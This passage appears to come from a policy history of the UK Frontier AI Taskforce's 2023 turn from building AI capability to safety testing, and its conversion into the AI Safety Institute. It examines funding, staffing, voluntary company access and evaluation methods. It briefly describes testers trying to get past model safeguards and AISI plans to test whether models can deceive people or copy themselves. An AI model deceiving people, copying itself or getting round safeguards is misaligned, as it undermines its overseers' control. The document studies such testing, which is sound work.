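The statement also shows that the Taskforce kept its April aims after it was renamed. Ministers wrote that its researchers and civil servants would develop safety research, "strengthen UK AI capability" and deliver uses for frontier models in the public sector. Capability and public services had fallen to second and third place, and ministers set no deadline for either. They also did not mention the original target for the first pilots, which was five weeks away.

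Ministers also changed how they described the taskforce's original purpose. In April, the £100 million was for a taskforce to help Britain "build and adopt" safe AI, and ministers used both verbs again on 7 June. They later told Parliament that the money had been to help the country "adopt" safe AI, omitting "build", which had encouraged people to expect a British model.

Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, was more explicit nine days later, when a member of the Lords asked how the government was helping the Taskforce to build safe frontier models. Camrose (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the Taskforce was "not competing with the labs in building frontier AI models". This meant the Taskforce would not build a British rival to GPT-4, though it left room for a smaller model trained on NHS records, for example. Yet in the same answer Camrose described the core mission as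 supporting the development and use of foundation models to "improve UK capabilities", and listed the evaluation of risks after that.

Camrose's answer is a reason not to read too much into the order of phrases in any one document. The case for a change in June rests on Sunak's assignment of the whole budget to safety, Hogarth's instructions and the disappearance of the pilots from the Taskforce's stated plans. Camrose's answer supports the narrower point that ministers still regarded capability as part of the Taskforce's mission at the end of September. They separated capability from safety only in November, when they created AISI. The government then credited the Taskforce with "four months" of building the AISI team, which dates the work from about the start of July and leaves out the spring.

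| Date in 2023 | Document | First-named purpose of the Taskforce | Place of "sovereign" or "capability" | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Funding announcement | Accelerate UK capability in foundation models | Both words prominent | Condition for adoption; Britain to set a global standard |
| 24 May | Statement after the meeting with AI companies | Advance capability and improve public services | "Capability" first; no "sovereign" | Second, to inform international approaches |
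| 7 June | Summit announcement | Build and adopt safe AI | Neither word | Subject of the summit, but not yet the Taskforce's main job |
| 12 June | London Tech Week speech | Safety research | "Capability" used only for computing and quantum spending | First, with the whole £100 million |
| 18 June | Appointment of Hogarth | Safety research | UK "capabilities" near the end | "A key focus" before the summit |
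| 7 September | First progress report | Evaluate risk at the frontier | "Capability" means the state's ability to test models | The whole mission |
| 19 September | Written statement to Parliament | Safety research, in the list of current tasks | UK "capability" second of three tasks | First task, and the reason for the new name |

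## Explanations for the change

When Sunak assigned the Taskforce's whole £100 million to safety in June 2023, he did not acknowledge changing the April plan, so he gave no reason for doing so. Participants and critics have since offered five explanations. More than one can be true, but they lead to different expectations about when ministers would have changed the remit and how they would have described the change.

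| Explanation | Who offers it | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm about the risks | Sunak, Hogarth and Clifford | A change soon after new warnings, and official talk of catastrophic harm |
| A diplomatic opening | Sunak in part, and outside commentators | A change tied to the summit and its deadline, and talk of being first |
| Too little money to compete | Hogarth | Less talk of building models once their cost was known |
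| The people appointed | Press critics | A change that follows appointments, in language like the appointees' own |
| The companies' interests | Press critics and some academics | Support from the companies that benefit, voluntary terms and no new law |

### Alarm about the risks

Sunak's own explanation is that the heads of the AI companies alarmed him. In a 2026 interview with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on the podcast Tools and Weapons (*AI's Mythos Moment*), he traced the summit to his Downing Street meeting with the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He recalled them saying that the technology was improving faster than they had expected and that political leaders had to prepare for new risks. He said he thought about it overnight and told his staff the next day, "We need to do something about this." He gave a similar account in The New York Times' *Inside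 the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The dates are consistent with this explanation. The government announced the summit two weeks after the meeting, and Sunak committed the £100 million to safety five days later. The experts' warning that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons came between the meeting and Sunak's commitment.

But Sunak had heard much of this before. The Observer's 2025 profile of Clifford reports that he arranged for Sunak to meet Altman shortly before Sunak became Prime Minister in 2022. According to several of the newspaper's sources, Sunak was impressed by a demonstration of ChatGPT but did not immediately understand its implications.

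*The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman investigation based on interviews with officials and advisers, reports that more warnings followed. Henry de Zoete, who came to Downing Street as an adviser in 2022, told the cabinet secretary that OpenAI and Anthropic executives had admitted at the White House that they could not fully explain their models' behaviour or say how dangerous it was. De Zoete arranged the same briefing for the British government. In early 2023 Altman played Sunak a convincing deepfake of the Prime Minister's own voice. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, warned a Cabinet Office minister that a superintelligent system might incite crowds far more effectively than Donald Trump's tweets had.

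If Dunn's sources are right, senior people in government knew about these fears months before April, when ministers still presented safety mainly as a condition for adopting AI. The warnings alone therefore did not change the policy, and something in May or June made Sunak act on them.

The official statement on the May meeting supports part of Sunak's later account. It mentioned "existential threats", which was unusual enough that Panickssery (2023) made it the headline of a forum post that evening, *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs*. But the statement also recorded that the chief executives agreed to help with AI capability and public services, which Sunak left out of his 2026 account. The New York Times traces AISI's origins to the same meeting, but that can only be true of its safety mission, because ministers had announced the Taskforce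 in March and funded it in April.

Hogarth gave the Lords Communications and Digital Committee a different reason for alarm in September 2023. He said that "people are giving briefings" about potentially serious increases in risk in some areas of national security, according to the transcript, *Large language models* (2023). He did not say who gave the briefings or when they began. He added that people "inside the frontier community" had started to point to dangers in cybersecurity and biosecurity, so at least some of the warnings came from AI researchers and companies rather than the intelligence agencies.

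Officials were more worried about future models than about those of 2023. A week after the summit, Clifford told the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the risk from existing models was "relatively low". GPT-4 had reportedly cost $60 million to train, and he expected companies to spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models due in 2024. Neither governments nor developers could predict what those models would be able to do. He described the summer of 2023 as "the calm before the storm". On this view the government needed a testing team before the new models arrived, which would explain why it put safety ahead of slower work on public services.

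Sunak's public language became starker as the summit approached. *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI* (Häberli, 2023) reproduced his speech of 26 October and highlighted his concerns about catastrophic misuse and humanity losing control of AI. In the same speech, Sunak called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology. His alarm may well have been sincere, but he was also promoting the summit.

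### A role for Britain

The Observer describes a government in a "scramble to understand how the UK could make its mark in AI". Dunn argues that Sunak had little choice, because Britain had no foundation models of its own and could only hope to convene the countries and companies that did. Sunak has said that even before the May meeting he was keen for Britain to be "positioning itself well".

The UK had an opportunity to lead internationally on AI safety. Clifford told MPs that the G7, the OECD and the United Nations were already discussing AI, but that Bletchley was the first international meeting to focus on AI safety. He added that in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy with that as the main outcome. By that standard, the summit could have succeeded before the Taskforce had tested any models.

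Safety was also an easier subject for a summit than growth. Countries compete for investment in AI, but they all have reasons to prevent an AI-assisted biological attack. Sunak made a similar argument for inviting China, whose leaders he thought would share many of his worries. A summit on sovereign capability would have been awkward because the guests would have included the American companies Britain wanted to depend on less.

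The summit best explains the timing of the change. Sunak wanted to hold it within about six months, which some officials doubted they could manage. He also wanted it to produce agreements, and he considered the most important to be that governments would learn to evaluate models independently of the companies. Britain would have struggled to ask other countries to do this without evaluators of its own, and a hospital pilot would not have helped. Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official responsible for digital technology, told MPs that the summit had been an "important test" for the Taskforce, which presented early findings at the roundtables.

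When the government announced the summit on 7 June, it gave the Taskforce no part in it, so ministers may have planned the two separately and combined them within days. Diplomacy also does not fully explain why the work continued after the summit. If Sunak had only wanted a successful event, he could have let the team return to the April plan in November. Instead he made the team a permanent institute, and Mian told MPs that its funding would continue at the same level until the end of the decade.

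In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Gill called the invitation to world leaders "a big play". He thought Sunak could justifiably point to some successes but doubted that voters would notice. If he was right, the summit had more to do with Sunak's standing abroad than with winning votes.

### The cost of competing

TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), published on the day of the September renaming, reported Hogarth's view that Britain could not compete with the technology giants in training frontier models. "People are spending $100 million just on a single training run," he said. He described safety research as "much less capital-intensive", so a government could still contribute meaningfully to it.

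Hogarth was right about what the Taskforce's £100 million could buy, but the cost of frontier models does not explain why ministers changed course in June. Wendy Hall's evidence to MPs and Altman's remark about the price of GPT-4 were both public before ministers announced the April plan. Hogarth spoke about two months after Sunak's decision, and he may have given a good reason for it that was not the original one.

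The cost of frontier training ruled out only one part of what people had hoped for in April. Britain could still have afforded to run pilots, buy AI from British companies or support smaller models. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British company that released open models, told the Lords that other governments were doing this. France had put €40 million into open-source AI and €500 million into wider work on language models since the Taskforce began. Abu Dhabi's government had funded an open model that rivalled GPT-3.5. Brooks's company would have benefited from similar spending in Britain, but his examples show that a country that could not match OpenAI had options besides safety research.

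The Taskforce may have lacked authority as much as money. Dunn reports that after ChatGPT's release, parts of Whitehall competed for staff, funding and control over AI policy, and that none could tell another department what to do. The Taskforce needed only the owning company's permission to test a model, but putting AI into hospitals or schools would have required cooperation from the departments that ran them.

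Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor and former member of the AI Council, told the Lords about a similar problem. He said a central team of experts can absorb new technology quickly but struggles to spread it through the rest of an organisation. Neither he nor Dunn gave this as the reason for the June decision, but it would help to explain why the cheaper parts of the April plan were dropped along with the idea of a British model.

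### Hogarth, Clifford, Rajkumar and de Zoete

Hogarth had made his views public before the government hired him. In an April 2023 essay for the Financial Times, he wrote that "God-like AI", meaning superintelligent AI, "could be a force beyond our control or understanding" and might bring about the "obsolescence or destruction of the human race". According to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he wanted companies to slow down, cooperate, accept some government oversight and spend more on alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. He had invested in more than 50 AI companies, and he told TIME that this had made him uncomfortable because he could see where the technology was heading and the public could not.

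The essay appeared about ten days before ministers announced the £100 million, so they could have known Hogarth's views when they chose him as chair. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists 12 June as the start of his role, the same day as Sunak's speech, although it elsewhere dates his appointment to 14 June. Either way, ministers must have chosen him by about the time they changed the Taskforce's priorities. They may have decided to prioritise safety first and then looked for a chair who shared that priority, or Hogarth may have influenced the decision while they were recruiting him. His recollection that he took the job with an instruction to build a research team favours the first possibility.

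The Taskforce departed in part from the essay's programme. It had no power to slow the companies down, and Hogarth told TIME that it would prioritise nearer-term risks, such as coding tools that could also help with cyber-attacks.

Clifford's involvement cannot by itself explain the switch, because he worked on the Taskforce under both remits. TIME's 2024 profile of him says he helped to design a body "to lead AI safety research" in the spring of 2023, but the plan that ministers published that April also included pilots and procurement.

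Matt Clifford has not behaved like a single-minded safety campaigner. In 2024 the Labour government asked him to write its plan for using AI to increase growth. ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?* quotes a critic who found it "puzzling" that the organiser of the safety summit had ended up "basically crafting the government's AI strategy". Clifford clearly did provide access to the top AI companies, whose leaders he knew on first-name terms. He told TIME that until 2023 governments had no established way of communicating with OpenAI and Anthropic.

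Nitarshan Rajkumar was the department's only frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived, which put him in an unusually strong position to influence policy. Few of his colleagues could have checked his technical advice. When he left in August 2024, UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that he counted the institute, the Bletchley summit and the AI Research Resource among the things he had created in government. Hogarth said he had done "an extraordinary amount" to make the institute happen. Through the AI Research Resource, Rajkumar was also building British capability. These later accounts do not show what he advised in May and June 2023.

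De Zoete is more likely than Hogarth to have influenced the June decision, though he has attracted less attention. He was already in Downing Street, had worked in Silicon Valley with Altman and had been passing on the companies' warnings. Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* credits him with leading Britain's approach to AI, including the summit and the creation of AISI, and says he was the Prime Minister's AI adviser until July 2024. The AI Security Institute later named him as its director. Dunn describes him as thrilled by the technology's potential and concerned about its power.

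### The charge of effective altruist influence

Some critics thought the effective altruism movement had captured the policy. Its followers try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and some give priority to preventing a catastrophe caused by AI. Politico reported on the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's AI plans. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* cited that story and added research by The Citizens, a journalism non-profit, into the backgrounds of the Taskforce's members.

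Much of Byline Times's evidence concerned two people. Paul Christiano, a member of the advisory board, had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with effective altruism. His Alignment Research Center was also one of the government's partners for the summit. David Krueger, one of the Taskforce's researchers, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies, by the newspaper's count.

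The article also reported ties to the industry. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had invested in Clifford's company, and Google had given millions of dollars to the research institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, another board member. These links might suggest influence by Google, but they are not evidence of influence by effective altruists.

The dates seriously weaken the charge. In June, Rajkumar was the department's only frontier AI researcher, and the government did not announce the advisory board until September. Christiano and Krueger could have influenced which risks the Taskforce studied, but their appointments came too late to explain why Sunak gave it the money to study them. Byline Times needed evidence about the people who advised Sunak in the spring, and it did not mention de Zoete. Effective altruists were also not the only people concerned about catastrophe. Sunak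 said that the heads of three leading AI companies had warned him in person.

DSIT did not answer Byline Times's request for comment, but officials later replied to the broader criticism. Mian told MPs in November that the conflict between people worried about present-day harms and those worried about existential risks was "massively oversold". Clifford said one presentation at Bletchley had covered bias. It showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when given clues that the user was working class.

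Both men were defending their own work, and Clifford acknowledged that the summit had focused on catastrophic risk. The critics were right about this focus, but they did not show that effective altruists had caused it.

### Hogarth's investments

Hogarth may also have had a financial interest in the change. He was an early investor in Anthropic, and a government programme on AI safety might have increased the value of companies that sold safe models or tools for testing them. He told the Lords that he and Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary, had reviewed all his investments and agreed which ones he should sell.

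The department's register lists four holdings that fell directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold the first three and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, although the department did not consider it within scope. He sold at the prices of June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from later events. He agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share confidential information with outside interests.

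These terms probably cost Hogarth a lot of money. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that Anthropic might soon be worth $900 billion, compared with about $4 billion at the start of 2023. Hogarth told the newspaper that selling had been "expensive" but right. In 2023 he had similarly joked to the Lords that there was "some definite lunacy" in giving up valuable shares for an unpaid job.

Hogarth remained a partner at his venture capital fund, Plural, but agreed to take no part in its decisions about companies directly within the institute's scope. The register made an exception for small, passive interests held through collective funds. These arrangements largely answer the claim that he stood to profit from the safety agenda. They do not address the claim that he brought a particular view of AI into government, since selling shares would not have changed what he believed. They also covered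 only Hogarth. When Byline Times asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, DSIT did not reply.

### The companies' interest in voluntary testing

Byline Times argued that large technology companies benefited from talk of future catastrophe because it drew attention away from present harms, and that they wanted to "pull up the drawbridge" against new competitors. Lawrence told the Lords that big companies had an interest in keeping their systems closed and that there was a "very serious danger of regulatory capture", meaning that rules would serve the companies they were supposed to control. An established company can afford elaborate safety requirements more easily than a start-up can. Voluntary testing is even better for the established company, which gains credibility and can negotiate the terms.

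The arrangements that followed were comfortable for the companies. About two months after Sunak announced the pledge, Hogarth would not tell TIME what access, if any, the Taskforce had obtained. In November, Clifford said officials were still negotiating detailed agreements with the three laboratories. They had not asked for full access to the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, which he thought the tests did not require. He admitted that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". Sunak said in 2026 that AISI's status as a technical body rather than a regulator had been "key to buying the trust of the labs".

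The companies did not all support the safety agenda. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, had complained, "You're putting people off AI." Brooks welcomed the Taskforce but wanted much more support for open models. Meta and Stability AI both released models for others to adapt, and restrictions justified on safety grounds could have hurt that business more than they hurt companies that kept their models closed. One would expect this division if commercial interests shaped the companies' attitudes.

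But the closed-model companies also had good reasons to like the April plan. Ministers had wanted to buy AI for public services, and OpenAI or Google could have supplied it, directly or through British firms. Testing was also a disadvantage to them because, as Clifford pointed out, every month spent on it kept a new model from customers. Neither Sunak nor Dunn describes a company asking ministers to redirect the Taskforce's money. Sunak also said he did not want to stifle the technology with heavy regulation, so the voluntary terms may have reflected his preferences as much as the companies'.

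Some participants later took jobs with the companies. Sunak advises Microsoft and Anthropic, and Clifford works for Anthropic. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI* called it "completely untenable" for an Anthropic executive to chair a public research agency, and Clifford agreed to step down after an interim period. Jobs taken years later are poor evidence of motives in 2023, but they are a reason for caution about what the two men say now. Sunak told his story about the three chief executives, one of whom was the head of Anthropic, on Microsoft's podcast.

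### Which explanations can hold together

Alarm about AI and Sunak's diplomatic aims explain the change better together than either does alone. The warnings explain why he chose safety, but they had reached the government long before he acted. The summit accounts for the hurry, though not for his decision to keep the testing team afterwards. Most likely, the May meeting gave him a cause when he was already looking for an international role, and the summit then gave the Taskforce an urgent job.

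The cost of frontier models made the turn to safety easier to defend, and the appointees made it possible to carry out. But cost is a weak explanation for the change, because nothing important about the cost was new in June. The claim of effective altruist influence is weaker still, at least as Byline Times presented it, because the people it focused on arrived too late to have caused the change. The companies' interests explain the voluntary terms better than the change of priorities, although the companies did help create the alarm about AI risk.

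All the first-hand explanations date from after the decision. Hogarth, Clifford and Mian gave theirs in the late summer and autumn of 2023, when they were defending a policy already under way. Sunak gave his fullest account three years later, after Anthropic's powerful Mythos model had made his early concern look prescient. He could honestly remember a single meeting as more decisive than it was.

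The public record does not include minutes of the 24 May meeting or the advice that officials gave Sunak between then and his speech on 12 June. It also does not show who gave the security briefings that Hogarth mentioned, or when ministers first approached him about the job. If they had approached him about a safety role before 24 May, the company heads' visit could not have been the turning point that Sunak remembers.

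## How the safety taskforce worked and spent its money

The Taskforce had to use £100 million to develop AI model tests that the government could trust. It needed researchers who understood the models and permission from the companies that owned them, and money alone could not secure either. By the Bletchley summit it had a small expert team, 11 partner organisations and a set of demonstrations, but was still negotiating over access.

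### Recruiting the researchers

Hogarth told the Communications and Digital Committee that by 12 September 2023 the research team had grown from Rajkumar alone to ten people "with real frontier expertise", from PhD level to professors. At some point between the September renaming and the creation of AISI, the department told an MP that the team had 14 people, in an answer republished by Parallel Parliament. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), Hogarth counted 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and hoped for 50 to 60 by the end of that year.

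Pay was the main obstacle to hiring. Hogarth told the Lords that the people he wanted could earn ten times as much in the private sector. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report, published on 30 October, he wrote that the government could not compete on pay but could "compete on mission". The Taskforce still recruited several senior people. Yarin Gal, an Oxford academic, became the first research director while keeping his university post, and Jade Leung left OpenAI, where she had led work on governance. Ollie Ilott came from the Prime Minister's private office to run the civil service side. In July 2023 a potential recruit had doubted that the Taskforce would ever attract someone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind, but Irving joined as a research director seven months later.

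Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from three years in June, all of them Rajkumar's, to 50 by early September and 150 by the end of October.

Measuring the research team by its combined years of experience made it seem to grow faster than it did. Hogarth announced in October that he had "tripled the capacity" of the team in seven weeks. The total years of experience had tripled, not the headcount. Tripling the ten people of September would have given him about 30, yet AISI had only 23 technical researchers three months later. One professor with two decades in the field would have added nearly as much to the total as seven recruits with Rajkumar's experience. A team of 20 would also gain 20 years annually, even if it hired no one and tested no models.

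Counting years of experience was reasonable in the first weeks, when the department had almost nobody who could design a test. It was much less useful by February 2024, when Hogarth still called it the "core KPI" (key performance indicator) and reported that the total had risen to 168 years. AISI had begun testing unreleased models by then, and the number and quality of its tests would have been a better measure. Two of the better-known people from 2023 were also leaving. David Krueger was returning to academia after six months, and Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had recruited in October to work on social harms, was to collaborate in other ways.

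### The advisory board and the partners

Hogarth announced a seven-member advisory board in September. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were AI researchers. Three others were national security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The other two were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a GP, and Clifford. Baroness Harding soon criticised the board for having no ethicist.

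The mix of AI researchers and security officials suited the risks Hogarth had put first. An AI researcher can make a model answer questions about a dangerous pathogen, but may not know whether the answers are right or would help an attacker. Government experts on biological weapons can judge that, and much of what they know is secret. Donelan gave this as a reason for the state to do its own testing. She added that tests on national security matters could have legal consequences for private companies.

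The Taskforce borrowed further expertise from outside organisations. Hogarth described the work of eight of them in his two reports of 2023.

| Partner | Work for the Taskforce |
|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit |
| Redwood Research | Contribute to the same programme as ARC Evals |
| RAND | Contribute to the same programme as ARC Evals |
| Trail of Bits | Study how frontier AI could affect cybersecurity |
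| Collective Intelligence Project | Develop tests of social effects, with its two founders on secondment |
| Center for AI Safety | Connect the Taskforce with other scientists |
| Apollo Research | Study how humans might lose control of AI systems |
| OpenMined | Build technical infrastructure that governments and researchers could share |

The other three were Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific, which Hogarth listed in October without describing their tasks. By February 2024 AISI had more than 20 partners, several of which were helping to build its tests.

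These partnerships saved the Taskforce months of work, but they complicate Hogarth's description of it as a "neutral third party". ARC Evals had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the work at Trail of Bits, had previously worked at OpenAI, where she led the safety evaluation of its programming model, Codex. In 2023 very few people had tested a frontier model, and most of them had done it for a developer. The Taskforce improved on companies checking themselves because it could choose its own questions and pay for the research, but it could not easily find experts without ties to those companies.

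### What the companies promised

The June pledge by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to give the government "early or priority access" to their models left the timing and extent of that access unclear. Early access implies that officials see a model before the public does, while priority access might mean only that they get it ahead of other users. The companies also had to settle how much testers could do. The public version of a chatbot has its safeguards switched on, but a tester with deeper access might study a version without them or train the model further.

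In September Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first report that the companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access". In October he wrote that his team had been working with them "to secure" it. This weaker claim fits Clifford's statement in November that officials were still negotiating the details.

The pledge was voluntary because no British law obliged a developer to show its models to the government. Donelan, the head of DSIT, told MPs after the King's Speech in November 2023 that there would be no AI bill in that session of Parliament. According to the House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), Viscount Camrose expected "binding requirements" eventually but preferred a non-statutory approach for the time being because it was more flexible. A voluntary arrangement was also faster, since Parliament could hardly have passed a law between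 Sunak's speech in June and the summit.

A company that refused access would have broken a promise but not the law. Officials could not fine the company, seize the model or delay its release. They could appeal to the company's executives or ask ministers to name the company in public. They could also wait for the release and test the model as ordinary customers, though a warning might then come too late to prevent misuse. If the company published the model for anyone to download, officials could test it without permission. As a last resort, they could advise ministers to legislate.

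The companies had reasons to cooperate. Government testers could draw on secret knowledge about weapons and cyber-attacks that a private laboratory lacked, and a company that had promised access would look bad if it withdrew. At Bletchley, nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. But even the original pledge did not transfer automatically from the Taskforce to AISI. The UK government wrote in November that it would "seek" the same access for the new institute.

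By February 2024 AISI had begun testing models before their release. Later that year, Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had found that AISI could not access some developers' models. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish the developer's reasons.

The strongest penalty available under a voluntary scheme is to name companies that refuse access, and ministers have to be willing to do it. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had let AISI test Gemini 3 before its release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on models being tested. There may have been good commercial or security reasons for this, but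 it meant a company could refuse access without the public finding out. After Clifford's move to Anthropic, the committee was still asking DSIT whether voluntary commitments were enough.

### How the team tested a model

Evaluators first have to make a general worry specific enough to test. If the worry is that AI could help hackers, they might ask whether a model would help someone with little training break into a company's network. Security specialists can then divide the attack into steps, and researchers can write tasks they know how to mark for each step.

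The researchers usually give the model each of these tasks many times because its answers vary. They also need a baseline, such as how far the same person would get with a search engine. AISI said in its founding paper that it would look for abilities that "meaningfully lower barriers" for an attacker. A model that only repeats textbook material may not lower those barriers, even if its answers look alarming.

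A model may do poorly on a test only because the testers failed to bring out an ability it has. Testers therefore try different instructions, give the model extra software tools or fine-tune it on examples of the task. Hogarth told the Lords that assessing a cyber risk required people who knew how to extend a model's capabilities in this way. AISI called the problem of missed abilities the "evaluation-capability gap" and planned research on it.

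Evaluators test the safeguards separately. They already know that the model can do something harmful, and they try to get past the measures that should stop it. They may write deceptive requests by hand or use software to generate thousands of them. At the end they report what they found, and the company decides whether to change the model, delay it or release it anyway.

The Taskforce presented its first results on the opening day of the Bletchley summit, in ten-minute demonstrations on four subjects: misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. One demonstration, which Clifford later described to MPs, showed class bias. Researchers can test for such bias by repeating a request and changing only the clues about the user. If the advice becomes consistently less ambitious, the clues are the likely cause.

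A result like this proves that a model can behave in a certain way, but not how often real users would get worse advice or whether other models have the same fault. Hogarth also hoped the demonstrations would persuade governments of "the need for coordinated action" before companies released more capable systems. They were a sensible use of ten minutes with ministers, but a demonstration that researchers choose for its effect is weaker evidence than an evaluation that could have come out either way.

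The science was also at an early stage. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Lords that officials had agreed warning signs for pandemics but not for the most catastrophic AI risks, and that no tests for AI were comparable even to the first stage of a medicine trial. OpenAI described scientific measurement of these risks as "nascent". The Taskforce was therefore inventing many of its tests as it used them.

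### Where the money went

In September 2023, Baroness Harding asked Hogarth how he intended to spend his budget. He said it was primarily for recruiting expert researchers. She replied that £100 million "does buy you quite a lot of them". When the committee's chair pressed him, Hogarth said he was describing only his first 11 weeks.

Salaries would have used only part of the money. If AISI had reached its target of 60 researchers at £200,000 each, they would have cost £12 million a year. The Taskforce also had to pay for civil servants, outside partners and computing. It first worked with the data science team in Downing Street to get computing power, and it expected to use Isambard-AI for larger experiments later.

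Hogarth's spending was subject to the same Treasury controls as the rest of DSIT's, and the department had to include it in its ordinary annual accounts. He therefore had less financial freedom than ministers' comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce might suggest.

Well-informed people disagreed about how long the £100 million was supposed to last. Neil Lawrence told the Lords it was for five years, or £20 million a year. The government's later figures fit a two-year budget, covering 2023–24 and 2024–25, much better. In November 2023 it promised to give AISI the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future* (2024) put the total at £400 million, far more than AISI would have received at £20 million a year.

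The Taskforce's reported budget for 2023–24 was £35.5 million. Subtracting this from £100 million leaves £64.5 million for 2024–25. Six years at that rate, up to 2029–30, would cost £387 million, which is close to Parliament's figure. This suggests that AISI's promised funding continued the Taskforce's larger second-year budget without increasing it.

Capital reportedly made up 86.6 per cent of the 2023–24 budget, or about £30.7 million, leaving about £4.8 million for other costs. The capital figure does not show how much the Taskforce spent on computers, because the Treasury generally counts research and development as capital spending too, on the grounds that the knowledge it produces has lasting value. The Taskforce's parent department, DSIT, mainly funded research, so for 2024–25 it asked Parliament for £13.8 billion of capital and only £0.6 billion for day-to-day spending.

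The government also said that AISI's money would come from its research and development budget, so the £30.7 million could have included researchers' pay and contracts with partners as well as equipment. The capital share is consistent with Hogarth's statement that he was spending mainly on people, and is not evidence that the Taskforce was buying the "foundation model infrastructure" in the April plan.

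### The AI Safety Institute

When the Taskforce became AISI in November 2023, ministers gave the institute a mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and left the Taskforce's other tasks to the rest of DSIT.

AISI's first function was to develop and run evaluations. The founding paper covered misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards and loss of control. It counted persuasion and large-scale disinformation as misuse, but by February 2024 Hogarth had narrowed the misuse work to cyber-attacks and chemical and biological risks. For loss of control, the team would test whether models could deceive people, copy themselves or help to create more powerful models.

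AISI's second function was basic safety research. Ministers accepted that evaluations might have "fundamental limitations" and that the government would need other tools. AISI might, for example, find a secure way to train a model on sensitive data, or develop better methods for making models safe if companies had neglected to do so. The government wanted it to focus on work that universities and companies were not doing.

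AISI was also to help governments, companies and researchers exchange information, though sharing was voluntary. Competition law and commercial secrecy made it hard for developers to discuss problems with one another, and the institute could act as an intermediary. It also staffed an international scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio chaired and the countries at Bletchley had agreed to support. Camrose told the Lords in May 2024 that the institute reported to the Technology Secretary and would publish its findings where appropriate, after considering commercial secrets and national security.

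AISI's refusal to certify models as safe reflected both the limits of its tests and its lack of legal power to stop a release. A certificate might have let a company blame the government if something went wrong, and would have made AISI responsible for decisions it did not control. But without the power to stop a release, AISI could find a serious danger and still have to rely on the company or ministers to act.

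By 2026 the AI Security Institute was several times larger than the team Hogarth had described two years earlier. In an account from before its move out of DSIT, the institute listed more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and over £15 million for research grants. It had priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. Its researchers tested models before and after release and gave away some of their testing software, including Inspect. They also studied cyber-attacks, safeguards, AI's influence on people and ways to control systems that might not behave as intended. According to the UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute*, the institute also worked with the Home Office on crime and with the Ministry of Defence's scientists on AI capabilities that could have both civilian and military uses.

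## What happened to the pilots, the computers and the idea of a British model

When the Taskforce became AISI in November 2023, only its safety research and evaluations moved into the new institute. The government wrote that the other "core parts" of the Taskforce's mission, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British AI capability, would remain in DSIT "as policy functions". These two functions had made up most of the April plan, but the paper that founded AISI covered them in one sentence.

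### What the two functions lost

A policy team in a government department advises ministers, drafts strategies and negotiates with other departments. It does not usually hire engineers or buy technology, which is what ministers in April had wanted the Taskforce to do. Hogarth, his advisory board and the money went to AISI. The government named no budget for the policy functions.

By the end of November the official responsible for AI capability was Sam Cannicott, a deputy director, which is the lowest grade of the senior civil service. He sat beside the minister, Viscount Camrose, when Camrose gave evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee. Neither Cannicott nor Hogarth could have ordered a hospital or a school to adopt AI, but Hogarth reported to the Prime Minister, and a reluctant department would have found him harder to ignore.

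There was a reasonable case for the split, because an institute that tested OpenAI's models while also buying them for the NHS would have had an awkward relationship with OpenAI. But ministers could have separated the jobs and still given each one a leader and a budget.

The split also meant that Hogarth's institute would not move on to the work on opportunities he had described to the Lords in September, even if its safety work went well.

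Few people would have noticed the loss from the news coverage. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported the division accurately but, like some other accounts, treated the Taskforce as if it had always been a safety body, which made the two functions left in DSIT seem secondary.

### The pilots

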